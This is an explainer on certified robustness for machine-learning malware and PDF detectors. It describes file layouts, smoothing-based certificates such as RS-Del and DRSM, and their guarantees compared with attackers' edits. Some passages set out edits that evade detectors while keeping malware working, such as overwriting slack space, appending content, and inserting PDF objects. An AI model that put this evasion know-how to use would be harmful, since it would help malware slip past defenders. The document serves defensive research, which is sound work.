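# Certified robustness of malware and PDF detectors compared with the edits attackers make

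## What a certificate promises and which parts of a file can be edited

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting a victim's files for ransom or opening a route for later attacks. Antivirus products traditionally recognise it by signatures, hand-made rules that match known samples. Signatures miss files nobody has seen before, and millions of new samples appear every day, according to *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017). Many products therefore add a machine-learning classifier, which learns from large collections of harmless and malicious files and scores each new file by how malicious it appears.

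Attackers can evade classifiers by altering a malicious file so that its score falls while its behaviour stays the same, for instance by adding material copied from an ordinary program. Machine-learning researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have defeated a good number of them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the defences in six of nine papers accepted for one conference in 2018 failed months before it took place.

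Certified robustness aims to replace the contest between attackers and defenders with a proof that no alteration to a given file within a stated limit can change the detector's verdict. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in malware detection as emerging but still exploratory. Its practical value depends on how the stated limits compare with the edits attackers make.

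### Two ways of reading a file

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in an instrumented environment, usually a virtual machine, and records its behaviour. Dynamic analysis needs more computing power, and some malware detects the environment and behaves differently there. It also works poorly with one common way of producing certificates, classifying incomplete copies of a file, because an incomplete program will generally not run, as Huang and colleagues point out.

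Static detectors work either from a file's raw bytes or from features an analyst chose in advance. For raw bytes, the usual research model is MalConv, a neural network introduced by Raff and colleagues. MalConv first turns each byte value into eight numbers learned in training, because byte values are labels rather than quantities. It then applies 128 pattern filters to consecutive windows of 500 bytes. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and a final layer converts those 128 responses into the probability that the file is malicious.

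Raff and colleagues chose this design because the contents of a Windows program can appear in almost any order, so an informative pattern should count wherever it appears. The same design also helps attackers. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) explains that the position of added bytes hardly affects MalConv's output, as long as the model's response to them outweighs its response to the original program.

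MalConv also has a length limit. The version in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) takes up to 2 MB, padding shorter files with a special token and cutting off the rest of longer ones. Its successor, MalConv2, raises the limit to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024). Bytes beyond the limit don't affect the verdict. Newer raw-byte detectors use Transformers, the network design behind language models, and some read PDF files as byte streams, as *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes. Most certification work on raw executables still uses MalConv.

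EMBER, a dataset from 2018, is the common standard for computed features. It comes with a fixed procedure for turning a Windows program into a list of numbers. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes it as a widely used benchmark. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) lists what the numbers measure: header fields, imported and exported functions, the frequency of each byte value, the randomness of the bytes in different parts of the file, counts of readable strings, and the name, length and randomness of each section. The long-standing version produces 2,381 numbers per file. The version that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released with *EMBER2024* produces 2,568, of which only the first 696 apply to formats such as PDF. The classifier is usually a large set of decision trees. EMBER's makers reported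 that their first model caught over 92.99% of malware at a false positive rate (the share of harmless files flagged as malicious) below 0.1%.

Software must parse a file to compute its features, and parsing sometimes fails on malware. Joyce and colleagues added 88 features that record parsing errors and warnings, partly because many malicious programs are malformed.

The two routes also require separating the problem space, which contains the real files that an attacker edits, from the feature space, which contains the numerical vectors that a detector computes from them. Many vectors don't correspond to any file. Demetrio and colleagues give an example in which byte 0 has the vector (1, 2) and byte 1 has the vector (1, 5). An attack that works on the numbers may arrive at (1, 4.5), which corresponds to no byte, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest vector that does. Mapping a vector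 back to a file is even harder with EMBER. In his lecture slides *Pick Two*, Demetrio notes that nobody can recover the original program from its feature vector, or easily tell how a small change in the vector relates to a change in the file.

### The layout of a Windows executable

Windows stores programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with a DOS header and a short DOS program, both kept for compatibility with older Microsoft systems. Modern Windows uses only two items in this area, the letters MZ at the start and a four-byte number giving the position of the PE header. The PE header and the "optional" header (compulsory for programs, despite its name) come next. They contain the processor type, the sizes of various regions and pointers to tables such as the list of imported functions. The section table follows, and each entry gives one section's name, position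 in the file, address in memory and permissions. The sections hold the code, data and resources such as images.

There is usually some slack space between sections. Each section's size on disk and starting position must be multiples of a number called the file alignment, according to Microsoft's reference for section headers. With an alignment of 512 bytes, a section with 1,300 bytes of content takes up 1,536 bytes, and the compiler fills the remaining 236 with zeros. A file may also have data after the last section. Digital signatures and debugging information belong there because the Windows loader, which copies a program into memory, does not load that part.

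This layout allows many edits that do not affect how the program runs. The table below draws on Demetrio et al. and Raff et al.

| Place | Edit that can leave the program working | Effect on the rest of the file |
|---|---|---|
| DOS header and DOS program | Overwrite all but the letters MZ and the four-byte pointer | None |
| Slack space | Overwrite the zeros | None |
| Some header fields, such as section names | Overwrite | None |
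| End of the file | Append any number of bytes | The file grows; existing bytes stay in place |
| Gap before the first section | Insert a block and correct the section table | All later bytes move along |
| New section | Add a table entry and a block of content | The headers change and the file grows |
| Code | Reorder functions and correct the addresses | Changes appear throughout the code |

A patch attack overwrites one contiguous block without changing the file's length, while an insertion attack adds bytes inside the file or at its end. The measured size of an insertion depends heavily on the metric. If an attacker inserts 512 bytes before the first section of a 1 MB program, nearly every byte moves, so a position-by-position comparison shows differences almost everywhere. The edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns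 one file into the other, is only slightly more than 512.

### The layout of a PDF

A PDF has a header, a body of numbered objects, a cross-reference table that records where each object is, and a trailer that points to the root object. Objects refer to one another, and a parser can build a tree by following the shortest path from the root to each object. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a malicious PDF with four objects. Its root has one branch for the pages and another, named OpenAction, that leads to JavaScript containing the exploit. The script runs when the document is opened.

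An attacker can add objects under almost any branch. Harmless documents often have branches for metadata or viewing preferences, so these are natural additions to a malicious one, as are whole pages copied from a harmless document. An attacker can also delete some parts of a file, because PDF readers tolerate some missing data. Many can decode a script without the field that states its length, and malware authors sometimes remove that field to mislead a detector.

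An edit's effect on a detector depends on the detector's features. PDFrate, an older research detector, uses 202 features. Many are counts of keywords, characters or pages, and attackers can raise some of these as high as they like by adding material. Hidost records only whether each of several thousand known paths is present in the tree. In Chen and colleagues' dataset, anything attackers insert under the pages branch can switch on at most 1,195 of Hidost's features, however many pages they add.

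### Four families of edits

Attackers make four broad kinds of edits. Appended content is extra material, often taken from harmless software, added to the end of the file. Injected sections are also extra material, but they have entries in the section table, so they look like part of the program. Packing compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a small routine that restores it when it runs. Rewriting replaces, moves or reorders the program's own instructions while preserving what they do.

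### What a certificate states

Let x be a file, f(x) the detector's verdict on it, and N(x) a neighbourhood of x, meaning a set of altered versions of x. In the definition that Huang and colleagues use, a certificate is a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

The neighbourhood is usually all files within some distance r of x. The certified radius is the largest r for which the method can prove the guarantee on that file. The detector may be robust at larger distances, because the method may fail to prove a guarantee that holds. Some certificates are probabilistic. Huang and colleagues estimate the detector's confidence by random sampling and set the procedure so that a certificate holds with 95% probability.

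Huang and colleagues calculate that checking every edit of up to 128 bytes would take more than 10^308 queries to the detector, so a certificate has to come from a mathematical argument about how the detector classifies files.

Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. If a detector classifies four of five files correctly, with certified radii of 0, 40, 130 and 200 bytes, its certified accuracy is 80% at radius 0, 60% at 40 bytes and 40% at 128 bytes. A certified accuracy therefore means little without its radius. Work on PDFs uses the term verified robust accuracy, and Chen and colleagues compute it on malicious files only, whereas the studies of executables also include harmless files.

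Every certificate relies on a threat model, which sets out the changes the attacker is assumed able to make and what the attacker knows. The certificates place few limits on knowledge. Huang and colleagues, for example, allow an attacker who knows every detail of the detector and has unlimited computing power. But the proof covers only attacks that stay within the stated set of changes. Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort because many attacks make small local edits that add up to a larger distance. The argument is weaker for appended content, where adding a longer block takes almost no extra effort.

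### A vote among ten chunks

Many certificates use smoothing, in which a base classifier labels many reduced versions of a file and the majority label becomes the prediction. In the simplest form, used by Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *DRSM*, each reduced version is a single chunk, a fixed-length run of consecutive bytes.

For example, a detector might split a 1,000 KB file into ten chunks of 100 KB and label eight malicious and two harmless, so the majority verdict is malicious. If an attacker overwrites one contiguous block of 100 KB, the block can touch at most two chunks, and changing both votes still leaves a malicious majority of six to four. A 200 KB block can touch three chunks and at worst produce a tie, which Saha and colleagues treat as malicious. A slightly larger block could reach a fourth chunk and change the count to four to six, so the certified radius of this file is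 200 KB in one block.

A block of p bytes can overlap at most Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 chunks of w bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each changed vote reduces the majority's lead by two, so a malicious verdict is safe, whatever the block contains, as long as the malicious votes outnumber the harmless votes by at least 2Δ.

Whether the proof covers an edit depends on how the changed bytes are spread across the file. An attacker who alters one byte in each of four chunks might change four votes, so a proof that covers a 200 KB edit in one place does not cover this four-byte edit. Inserting one byte at the front of the file shifts every later byte by one position, which slightly changes the contents of all ten chunks.

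### Comparing a certificate with a real edit

Certificates use units that can't be converted into one another, so a larger number in one unit is no evidence of a stronger guarantee than a smaller number in another. Huang and colleagues count single-byte edits anywhere in a file, while Saha and colleagues measure one contiguous block. Chen and colleagues use subtree distance, the number of top-level branches that differ between two PDF trees. Other proofs limit the distance between two feature vectors. Under subtree distance, changing a PDF's metadata and adding a thousand pages each count as one, although the metadata change can affect at most four of Hidost's features and the added pages can affect more than a thousand. Conversely, an attacker can overwrite a program's entire DOS header and barely change its EMBER feature vector.

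A certificate also applies only to files close to one particular file. If the detector flags a malicious program with a certified radius of 100 bytes, it will flag every version within 100 bytes of that program. The certificate does not cover a version 150 bytes away, which has its own verdict and radius. A certificate also does not show that the verdict is right. If a detector wrongly passes a malicious file as harmless, the same mathematics can certify that wrong verdict for every file within the radius.

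The neighbourhood rarely matches the set of files an attacker would want to produce, and it usually includes many broken ones. Most random changes to a program's code would stop it from working, and some deletions from a malicious PDF would remove the exploit, but the verdict must stay the same for all of these files. Huang and colleagues accept the extra files because functionally equivalent files are hard to specify, let alone analyse, and because including the extra ones only makes the guarantee stricter than necessary. But Chen and colleagues point out that heavily altered malware can be hard for the classifier to distinguish from a harmless document, so a detector trained to flag all of it will start to flag harmless documents as well. They cite an earlier PDF detector whose false positive rate rose as high as 85% when it was retrained on evasive samples without a provable guarantee.

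The neighbourhood can also leave out working files. A packed copy of a program does the same thing as the original when run, but most of its bytes are different, so it may lie far outside any radius of hundreds of bytes. The detector may still flag the packed copy, but the original's certificate does not guarantee that it will.

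## Proofs that cover byte edits anywhere in an executable

Huang and colleagues measure their certificates in edit distance, which gives the broadest threat model for raw bytes. Their method, RS-Del (randomized deletion), is a form of smoothing like the vote among ten chunks, but it creates the reduced versions of a file by deleting bytes at random.

### From random deletion to a vote

RS-Del deletes each byte of a file independently with a fixed probability p. The remaining bytes are joined in their original order, and a base classifier, in this case MalConv, labels them malicious or harmless. At p = 0.995, a 256,000-byte program shrinks to about 1,280 bytes drawn from throughout the file, and very few instructions remain intact. Classifiers trained on complete files generally do badly on such input, so Huang and colleagues train MalConv on files with bytes deleted in the same way.

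Let μ be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a randomly thinned copy. Calculating μ exactly would mean checking every possible subset of the file's bytes, so the method estimates it. It chooses the label using 1,000 thinned copies, then uses 4,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on μ that holds with 95% probability. The certificate uses this bound in place of μ. Let ν be the share of votes the label needs to win, which is 0.5 by default.

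### How the longest common subsequence limits the change

Suppose an attacker turns a file x into x′. The longest common subsequence of the two files is the longest string of bytes that can be obtained from each by deleting bytes. For example, if x is P Q R S T and x′ is P Q X S T, the longest common subsequence is P Q S T. Let a be the number of bytes in x outside this subsequence, and b the number of bytes in x′ outside it. In this example, a and b are both 1.

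Random deletion removes all a of those bytes from x with probability p^a, and all b of the extra bytes from x′ with probability p^b. In both cases, a random thinning of the common subsequence remains. The base classifier then receives samples from the same distribution, whichever file they came from, so it votes for the winning label at the same rate, c.

The other samples of x make up a share 1 − p^a of the total. At most, all of them voted for the winning label, so

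μ ≤ p^a · c + (1 − p^a).

At worst, none of the other samples of x′ vote for it, so its new share μ′ satisfies

μ′ ≥ p^b · c ≥ p^(b−a) · (μ − 1 + p^a).

The argument uses only one property of the base classifier, its vote share. It also explains why a method that only deletes bytes can protect against insertions and overwriting, because deletion can reduce the original and altered files to the same remaining bytes.

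An overwritten byte adds one to both a and b, an inserted byte adds one to b, and a deleted byte adds one to a. Huang and colleagues show that, of all the ways to spend r edits, overwriting r bytes gives the lowest guaranteed vote, μ − 1 + p^r. The verdict is safe as long as this stays at or above ν, which gives

certified radius = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With a unanimous vote (μ = 1), the default threshold (ν = 0.5) and p = 0.995, the radius is log 0.5 / log 0.995 = 138.3, which rounds down to 138 bytes. No detector can exceed this radius at that deletion rate. If 90% of the votes agree, the radius falls to 101 bytes, and at 75% it falls to 57. Sampling also reduces the radius slightly. When all 4,000 sampled copies vote the same way, the exact 95% lower bound on μ is about 0.99925, which gives a radius of 137 bytes.

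### An attacker who only inserts bytes

Many edits to working programs only add material, but a certificate against insertions alone has the same maximum radius as one that also covers other edits. When an attacker inserts k bytes, the whole original file is the common subsequence, so a = 0 and b = k. The guaranteed vote is then p^k · μ, and the radius is ⌊log(ν/μ) / log p⌋. With a unanimous vote at the default threshold, this is again log 0.5 / log 0.995, or 138 bytes. Ruling out other edits increases the radius only when the vote is split. At μ = 0.9, for example, the radius is 117 bytes instead of 101.

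In the RS-Del paper's summary of formulas, Huang and colleagues count the edits that lead from the altered file back to the original, so an insertion in the summary reverses a deletion by the attacker. The formula for insertions, log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p, therefore applies to attackers who only delete, though a reader could easily take it to cover attackers who insert. It grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. With 4,000 unanimous votes it gives 1,297 bytes, which makes sense because the base classifier has already voted on copies with almost everything deleted. The formula is of limited use for executables, since removing bytes from a program tends to break it.

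*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to text with more than two possible labels. It also works in the opposite direction, starting from the text that the classifier receives and checking whether the version before tampering would have had the same label. In this direction, the guarantee is largest for bytes that the attacker inserts. For malware, if the detector labels all 4,000 copies of a program harmless, an attacker can't have made that program by inserting fewer than about 1,300 bytes into a file that the detector would have flagged. Inserting 139 bytes might still flip a verdict, but the resulting vote would be close.

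### Results on two collections of programs

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two sets of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. For Sleipnir2, they took malware from a public repository and harmless files from a Windows 7 machine where they had installed over 300 software packages. VTFeed is a sample of files that users submitted over two weeks in 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus products. A VTFeed file counts as malicious if at least 40 products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and the rest were left out. The detectors' false positive rate was 0.5% in all the certification experiments.

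| Dataset | Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Median radius as share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.2269% |
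| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 0.0122% |

The best compromise on Sleipnir2 is a deletion rate of 99.5%, where the median radius is 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. At a radius of 128 bytes, the certified accuracy is 91%. Raising the rate to 99.9% multiplies the radius by five but lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

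The median radius for each deletion rate is at or very near the ceiling, which means that the votes on a typical file are almost unanimous. A more accurate base classifier could certify more files, but it could raise the median radius by at most a few bytes. A larger increase would require a higher deletion rate or a different threshold.

A detector can work even when each copy it sees keeps only 0.5% of a program. The thousand copies that decide the label together cover over 99% of the bytes, but each vote draws on only a small sample. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion well, such as a file's size and the frequency of each byte value, and that detection may simply be easy on these datasets. The VTFeed results give some support to the second explanation for Sleipnir2. VTFeed's files appear to be about twice as long, judging by the radii as a share of file size,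 so more bytes survive at the same deletion rate. Yet at 99% deletion, accuracy is 86.9% on VTFeed and 98.1% on Sleipnir2. Sleipnir2's harmless files all came from one installation, and they may differ from the malware in ways that have little to do with whether a file is malicious.

The 137-byte figure comes from the easier collection. On VTFeed, which is closer to what an antivirus product scans in practice, the largest reported median is 68 bytes, with a 12-point loss of accuracy. VTFeed's terms of use kept the files off the university's computing cluster, so the researchers tried fewer settings on VTFeed.

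An edit of about a hundred bytes can matter against older defences. Huang and colleagues ran a set of industry rules for YARA, a widely used signature tool, on a sample of VTFeed. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could break most of those matches by editing fewer than the 128 bytes that RS-Del certifies for most files in Sleipnir2.

### Favouring malicious files

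Attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious, so a defender can accept a smaller certified radius on harmless files to get a larger one on malicious files. RS-Del does this by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file. Huang and colleagues also made the base classifier stricter to hold the false positive rate at 0.5%. They used a deletion rate of 99.5% in these tests on Sleipnir2.

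| Share of votes needed to flag a file | Median radius, malicious files (bytes) | Median radius, harmless files (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 506 | 0 |

The detector missed about 7% of malware at every setting, so the larger radius reduces little besides the protection of harmless files. The radius stops growing at 582 bytes, well below the ceiling of 918 for a 1% threshold. With a low threshold, small shortfalls in the vote reduce the radius a lot. A radius of 582 bytes corresponds to a vote of about 96% for malicious, and a stricter base classifier votes malicious less often.

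### Counting instructions, and the cost of certifying

RS-Del can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. To do this, Huang and colleagues split each program with Ghidra, which translates machine code into readable instructions. The formula stays the same, but the radius counts instructions, plus any bytes that are not part of one. At a 99.5% deletion rate, the median radius is 137 of these units and the accuracy is 96.8%. Raising the rate to 99.9% increases the median radius to 689 units but lowers the accuracy to 86.1%.

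These certificates cover more code edits than byte-level ones do, because rewriting all five bytes of an instruction counts as one edit. They have no advantage against added data, where each byte still counts separately. An edit may also count as many if it causes the tool to split the following code differently.

Certification takes a lot of computing time. The ordinary MalConv classified the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files in five minutes. Certifying them at a 95% deletion rate took 65 hours when deleting bytes, about 17 seconds per file, and 140 hours when deleting instructions. VTFeed's 27,832 test files took 500 hours on a different machine. The researchers had not optimised their code, and most of the time went on generating the thinned copies. For a 1 MB file at 99% deletion, producing 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds, while classifying them with the neural network took 0.04 seconds. A faster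 implementation could probably cut the time considerably.

### Masking bytes instead of deleting them

The closest alternative is randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi developed for images and Huang and colleagues adapted to executables. It replaces a fixed number of randomly chosen bytes with a special blank value and leaves the file's length unchanged. Its certificate covers only substitutions, so it does not hold if an attacker inserts even one byte.

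For a file of n bytes of which k stay visible, the guaranteed vote after r substitutions is

μ − 1 + C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bytes out of n. The fraction is the probability that none of the r altered bytes is among the visible ones, and so plays the same part as p^r in RS-Del. Huang and colleagues prove that RS-Del's bound is always at least as good for the same vote. The difference is tiny for files of ordinary length: with 1,280 visible bytes out of 256,000, a unanimous vote gives 138 bytes under either method.

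In practice RS-Del did better by a wider margin. When the two methods hid the same share of the file, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 at every radius, even though its certificates also cover insertions and deletions. This is likely because MalConv learned more slowly and less well from masked files, which consist almost entirely of blanks. Each pass through the training data also took about five times as long with masking, since it doesn't shorten the file.

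Levine and Feizi's certificate is provably the best possible for masking when the proof may use only the vote share. RS-Del matches that certificate on substitutions, so RS-Del's own proof could be tightened only slightly for those edits.

### Why the radius stays small

A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves fewer bytes to classify. For a file of n bytes, an average of s = (1 − p)n survive. With a unanimous vote at the default threshold, the radius r is log 0.5 / log p. When p is close to 1, this is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Multiplying the two gives

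r × s ≈ 0.69 × n.

Random deletion removes the attacker's bytes and the program's own bytes at the same rate. The original verdict is guaranteed only if at least half of the thinned copies contain none of the attacker's bytes, so on average no more than about 0.69 of those bytes can survive per copy. If the attacker's edit is a hundredth of the file's length, each copy therefore keeps at most about 69 of the program's bytes on average, however long the program is.

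The table applies this to a 256,000-byte file, which is close to the typical size in Sleipnir2.

| Certified radius (bytes) | Average number of bytes left to classify |
|---|---|
| 138 | 1,280 |
| 354 | 500 |
| 692 | 256 |
| 17,200 | 10 |
| 2.1 million | 0.08 |

MalConv's filters span 500 bytes, so beyond a radius of about 350 the classifier has too little input to fill one. Accuracy in the experiments fell at roughly that point. The last two radii are the median edit distances of two published attacks that Huang and colleagues ran against their detector. Ten scattered bytes are hardly enough to tell malware from ordinary software. At a radius of 2.1 million, about 92% of the thinned copies would be empty, and the base classifier gives every empty copy the same label. The certificates would still be valid, but the detector would be useless because all files of this length would get the same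 verdict.

Lowering the flagging threshold relaxes the limit for malicious files, but only by a fixed factor. If 1% of the votes are enough to flag a file, the constant rises from 0.69 to 4.6. A radius of 17,200 bytes then leaves about 69 bytes to classify, and a radius of 2.1 million bytes still leaves less than one byte.

No proof that uses only the vote share could remove this limit. For example, a base classifier might vote malicious unless it finds a byte value that never occurs in a particular malicious file. The vote on that file is unanimous. If the attacker inserts r copies of the missing value, the malicious share falls to exactly p^r, which drops below one half at 139 bytes when p is 0.995. A trained network is unlikely to be this fragile, but a proof based only on the vote share has to allow for the possibility. Certifying a larger radius requires either knowledge of how the base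 classifier works or a narrower set of edits. RS-Del treats a thousand edited bytes the same whether they are together or scattered. Certificates for a single contiguous block can cover more bytes because they exclude scattered edits.

### Later methods

RS-Del uses one deletion rate for all files. At 99.5% it leaves about 50 bytes of a 10,000-byte program and 10,000 bytes of a 2 MB one, although both get the same ceiling of 138. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, vary the rate with the length of the input. In their experiments the rate for an input of length n is

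max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is a minimum rate that keeps the radius of short inputs from falling to zero. Above that minimum, an average of k elements survive whatever the input's length. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts inputs into groups by length and searches for the best k in each group.

A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because an attacker who adds material changes the input's length and therefore the rate. The same remaining sequence then has different probabilities under the original and altered inputs. *AdaptDel* handles this by finding the least favourable way the known votes could be distributed among remaining sequences of different lengths. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to a given radius.

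This spreads the protection more sensibly but does not loosen the limit. Overwriting bytes doesn't change the file's length, and therefore doesn't change the deletion rate, so the bound is the same as RS-Del's except for a negligible term. The radius multiplied by the number of survivors still cannot exceed about 0.69 times the length. For a 2-million-byte program with 1,280 survivors, the ceiling would rise from 138 to about 1,080 bytes, still only 0.05% of the file.

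The figure for executables is only a calculation, because *AdaptDel* tested edits to whole words in four collections of text and used no malware. The paper reports that the number of altered texts a typical certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but the radius needs to grow by only a few words for that, since each extra word multiplies the count by the size of the vocabulary and the number of positions. On a collection of news articles averaging 270 words, the mean radius rose from 4.9 words with the fixed-rate method, *CERT-ED*, to 5.7 with AdaptDel and 10.7 with AdaptDel+. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.9% and 95.1%, respectively. *CERT-ED*'s own tests on five text collections gave median radii of two to eight words.

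Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid the limit by using knowledge of the network itself. They multiply together a bound for each layer to get an upper bound on how much a single edit can change the difference between two labels' scores. Dividing the actual difference by this upper bound gives the radius. The method needs no deletion or voting and only one run of the network, and its certificates hold with certainty. But the upper bound is very conservative. On short news items, 38.8% of test texts were correctly classified and certified against one changed character, and 13.9% against two. The method is also designed for networks that add up their responses across the whole input, whereas MalConv keeps only the strongest response of each filter.

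In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to EMBER feature vectors instead of bytes. They divide each vector's 2,381 numbers into groups of about 50, set a random fifth of the groups to zero, add noise to some of the rest and take a vote over 50 such versions. The certificate limits how far the feature vector may move, not how many bytes may change, so it does not change the limit on byte edits.

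## Proofs that cover one contiguous block of an executable

With RS-Del's random deletion, even a small edit affects many votes. When each vote is instead based on a separate chunk of the file, an edit affects only the votes for the chunks it overlaps, so a proof can cover much larger edits if they form one contiguous block.

Levine and Feizi developed this approach for images, to defend against attackers who paste a small patch onto a picture. Two groups adapted it to executables in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of DRSM. *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) presented a similar detector with certificates against overwriting and appending. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized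 Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificates to content inserted inside a file.

The technique is called de-randomized smoothing because it involves no sampling. A file has few enough chunks that the detector can classify them all, so the vote count is exact. The certificates therefore hold with certainty, unlike those of RS-Del.

### Two ways to divide a file

DRSM divides every file into the same number of chunks. Saha and colleagues first bring each file to 2 MB, adding zeros to the end of shorter files and cutting off the end of longer ones, and then divide it into between 4 and 24 chunks. With eight chunks, each is 256 KB long. Their code trains a separate model for each position, so one model is trained only on the first eighth of each file, another only on the second eighth, and so on.

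Gibert and colleagues fix the length of the chunks instead, at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes, so longer files produce more votes. A single model classifies all the chunks, and in training it receives one chunk from a random place in each file, labelled malicious or harmless according to the whole file. The model is less accurate on single chunks than a detector that reads the whole file, but voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. With 512-byte chunks, the MalConv version classifies 96.1% of test files correctly, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary MalConv.

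### How many votes an edit can change

As in the ten-chunk example, an overwritten block of p bytes can change at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 votes, where z is the chunk length. With n_m malicious and n_b harmless votes, a malicious verdict is safe if

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

A harmless verdict needs a lead of more than 2Δ, because ties count as malicious.

Appended bytes mostly form new chunks. These can add harmless votes but can't take away malicious ones, so each new chunk reduces the lead by only one, whereas a changed vote reduces it by two. For insertions, Gibert and colleagues therefore use the weaker condition

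n_m ≥ n_b + Δ.

Suppose a file of L bytes divides exactly into an even number of chunks, and all of them vote malicious. The first condition then covers an overwritten block of up to L/2 − z bytes, and the second covers an insertion of up to L − z bytes.

Chunk length hardly affects either limit. Reducing it from 4,096 bytes to 512 adds only 3,584 bytes to the radius, whatever the file's length. Random deletion has a much harsher trade-off between the radius and the number of bytes left to classify. A chunk detector can give the base classifier 4,096 bytes at a time and still protect against an edit to nearly half the file, as long as the edit is a single block.

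### A file with 500 chunks

Suppose a detector divides a malicious program of 256,000 bytes into 500 chunks of 512 bytes and classifies every chunk as malicious. An attacker who overwrites one block of 127,488 bytes can alter at most 250 chunks. Even if all 250 are then classified as benign, the vote is tied, and the detector still flags the file. An attacker who instead appends a block of 255,488 bytes adds 499 chunks, which cannot outvote the original 500.

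Yet 251 single-byte edits, or 0.1% of the file, could flip the verdict if each is in a different chunk, because the vote could then be 249 to 251.

The same count also implies that overwriting any 250 bytes, however scattered, cannot flip this verdict, because each byte belongs to only one chunk. That is more than the 138 bytes RS-Del certifies at its best setting, but the guarantee covers only overwriting.

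Many attacks change a file in several places. For these, Gibert and colleagues calculate Δ separately for each block and add the results. Each block adds at least two to the total, however short it is. The table shows what their conditions cover in the 500-chunk file.

| Shape of the edit | Overwritten bytes covered | Inserted bytes covered |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 127,488 | 255,488 |
| Ten equal blocks | 122,880 | 250,880 |
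| Separate blocks of 512 bytes | 64,000 (125 blocks) | 128,000 (250 blocks) |

Dividing an edit into ten pieces makes little difference, but dividing it into pieces the size of a chunk halves the guarantee.

### Results for DRSM

The smallest edit that Saha and colleagues' formula allows for is a block that touches two chunks. The table gives the results for that case and the longest block it covers, which is one chunk long.

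| Number of chunks | Accuracy | Longest block covered (KB) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 512 | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 256 | 40.9% |
| 12 | 95.9% | about 171 | 46.2% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 128 | 49.2% |
| 20 | 91.2% | about 102 | 52.7% |
| 24 | 90.2% | about 85 | 54.0% |

The 8-chunk version certifies 40.85% of test files against a block of 255 KB. The 24-chunk version certifies 53.97%, but against a block about a third as long, and its accuracy without an attack is only 90.24%. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the shorter chunks, which are less likely to contain enough signs of malware for a stable prediction.

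A fair comparison needs a fixed block size. For 200 KB, a tenth of a 2 MB file, Saha and colleagues state a certified accuracy of 37% to 64%. Their detailed test results give a lower range:

| Number of chunks | Chunks a 200 KB block can touch | Certified accuracy at 200 KB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 40.9% |
| 12 | 3 | 32.9% |
| 16 | 3 | 31.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 47.1% |
| 24 | 4 | 45.1% |

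The 37% may come from reading a graph, since a straight line between the plotted results for 16 chunks passes through about 38% at 200 KB. But certified accuracy falls in steps, because a block slightly longer than one chunk can touch a third chunk, so the proofs do not cover intermediate points on that line. The 64% does not appear in the detailed results, where the highest value for any block size, including the training files, is 59.1%. The detailed results therefore support a range of 12% to 47%, or 32% to 47% without the 4-chunk version.

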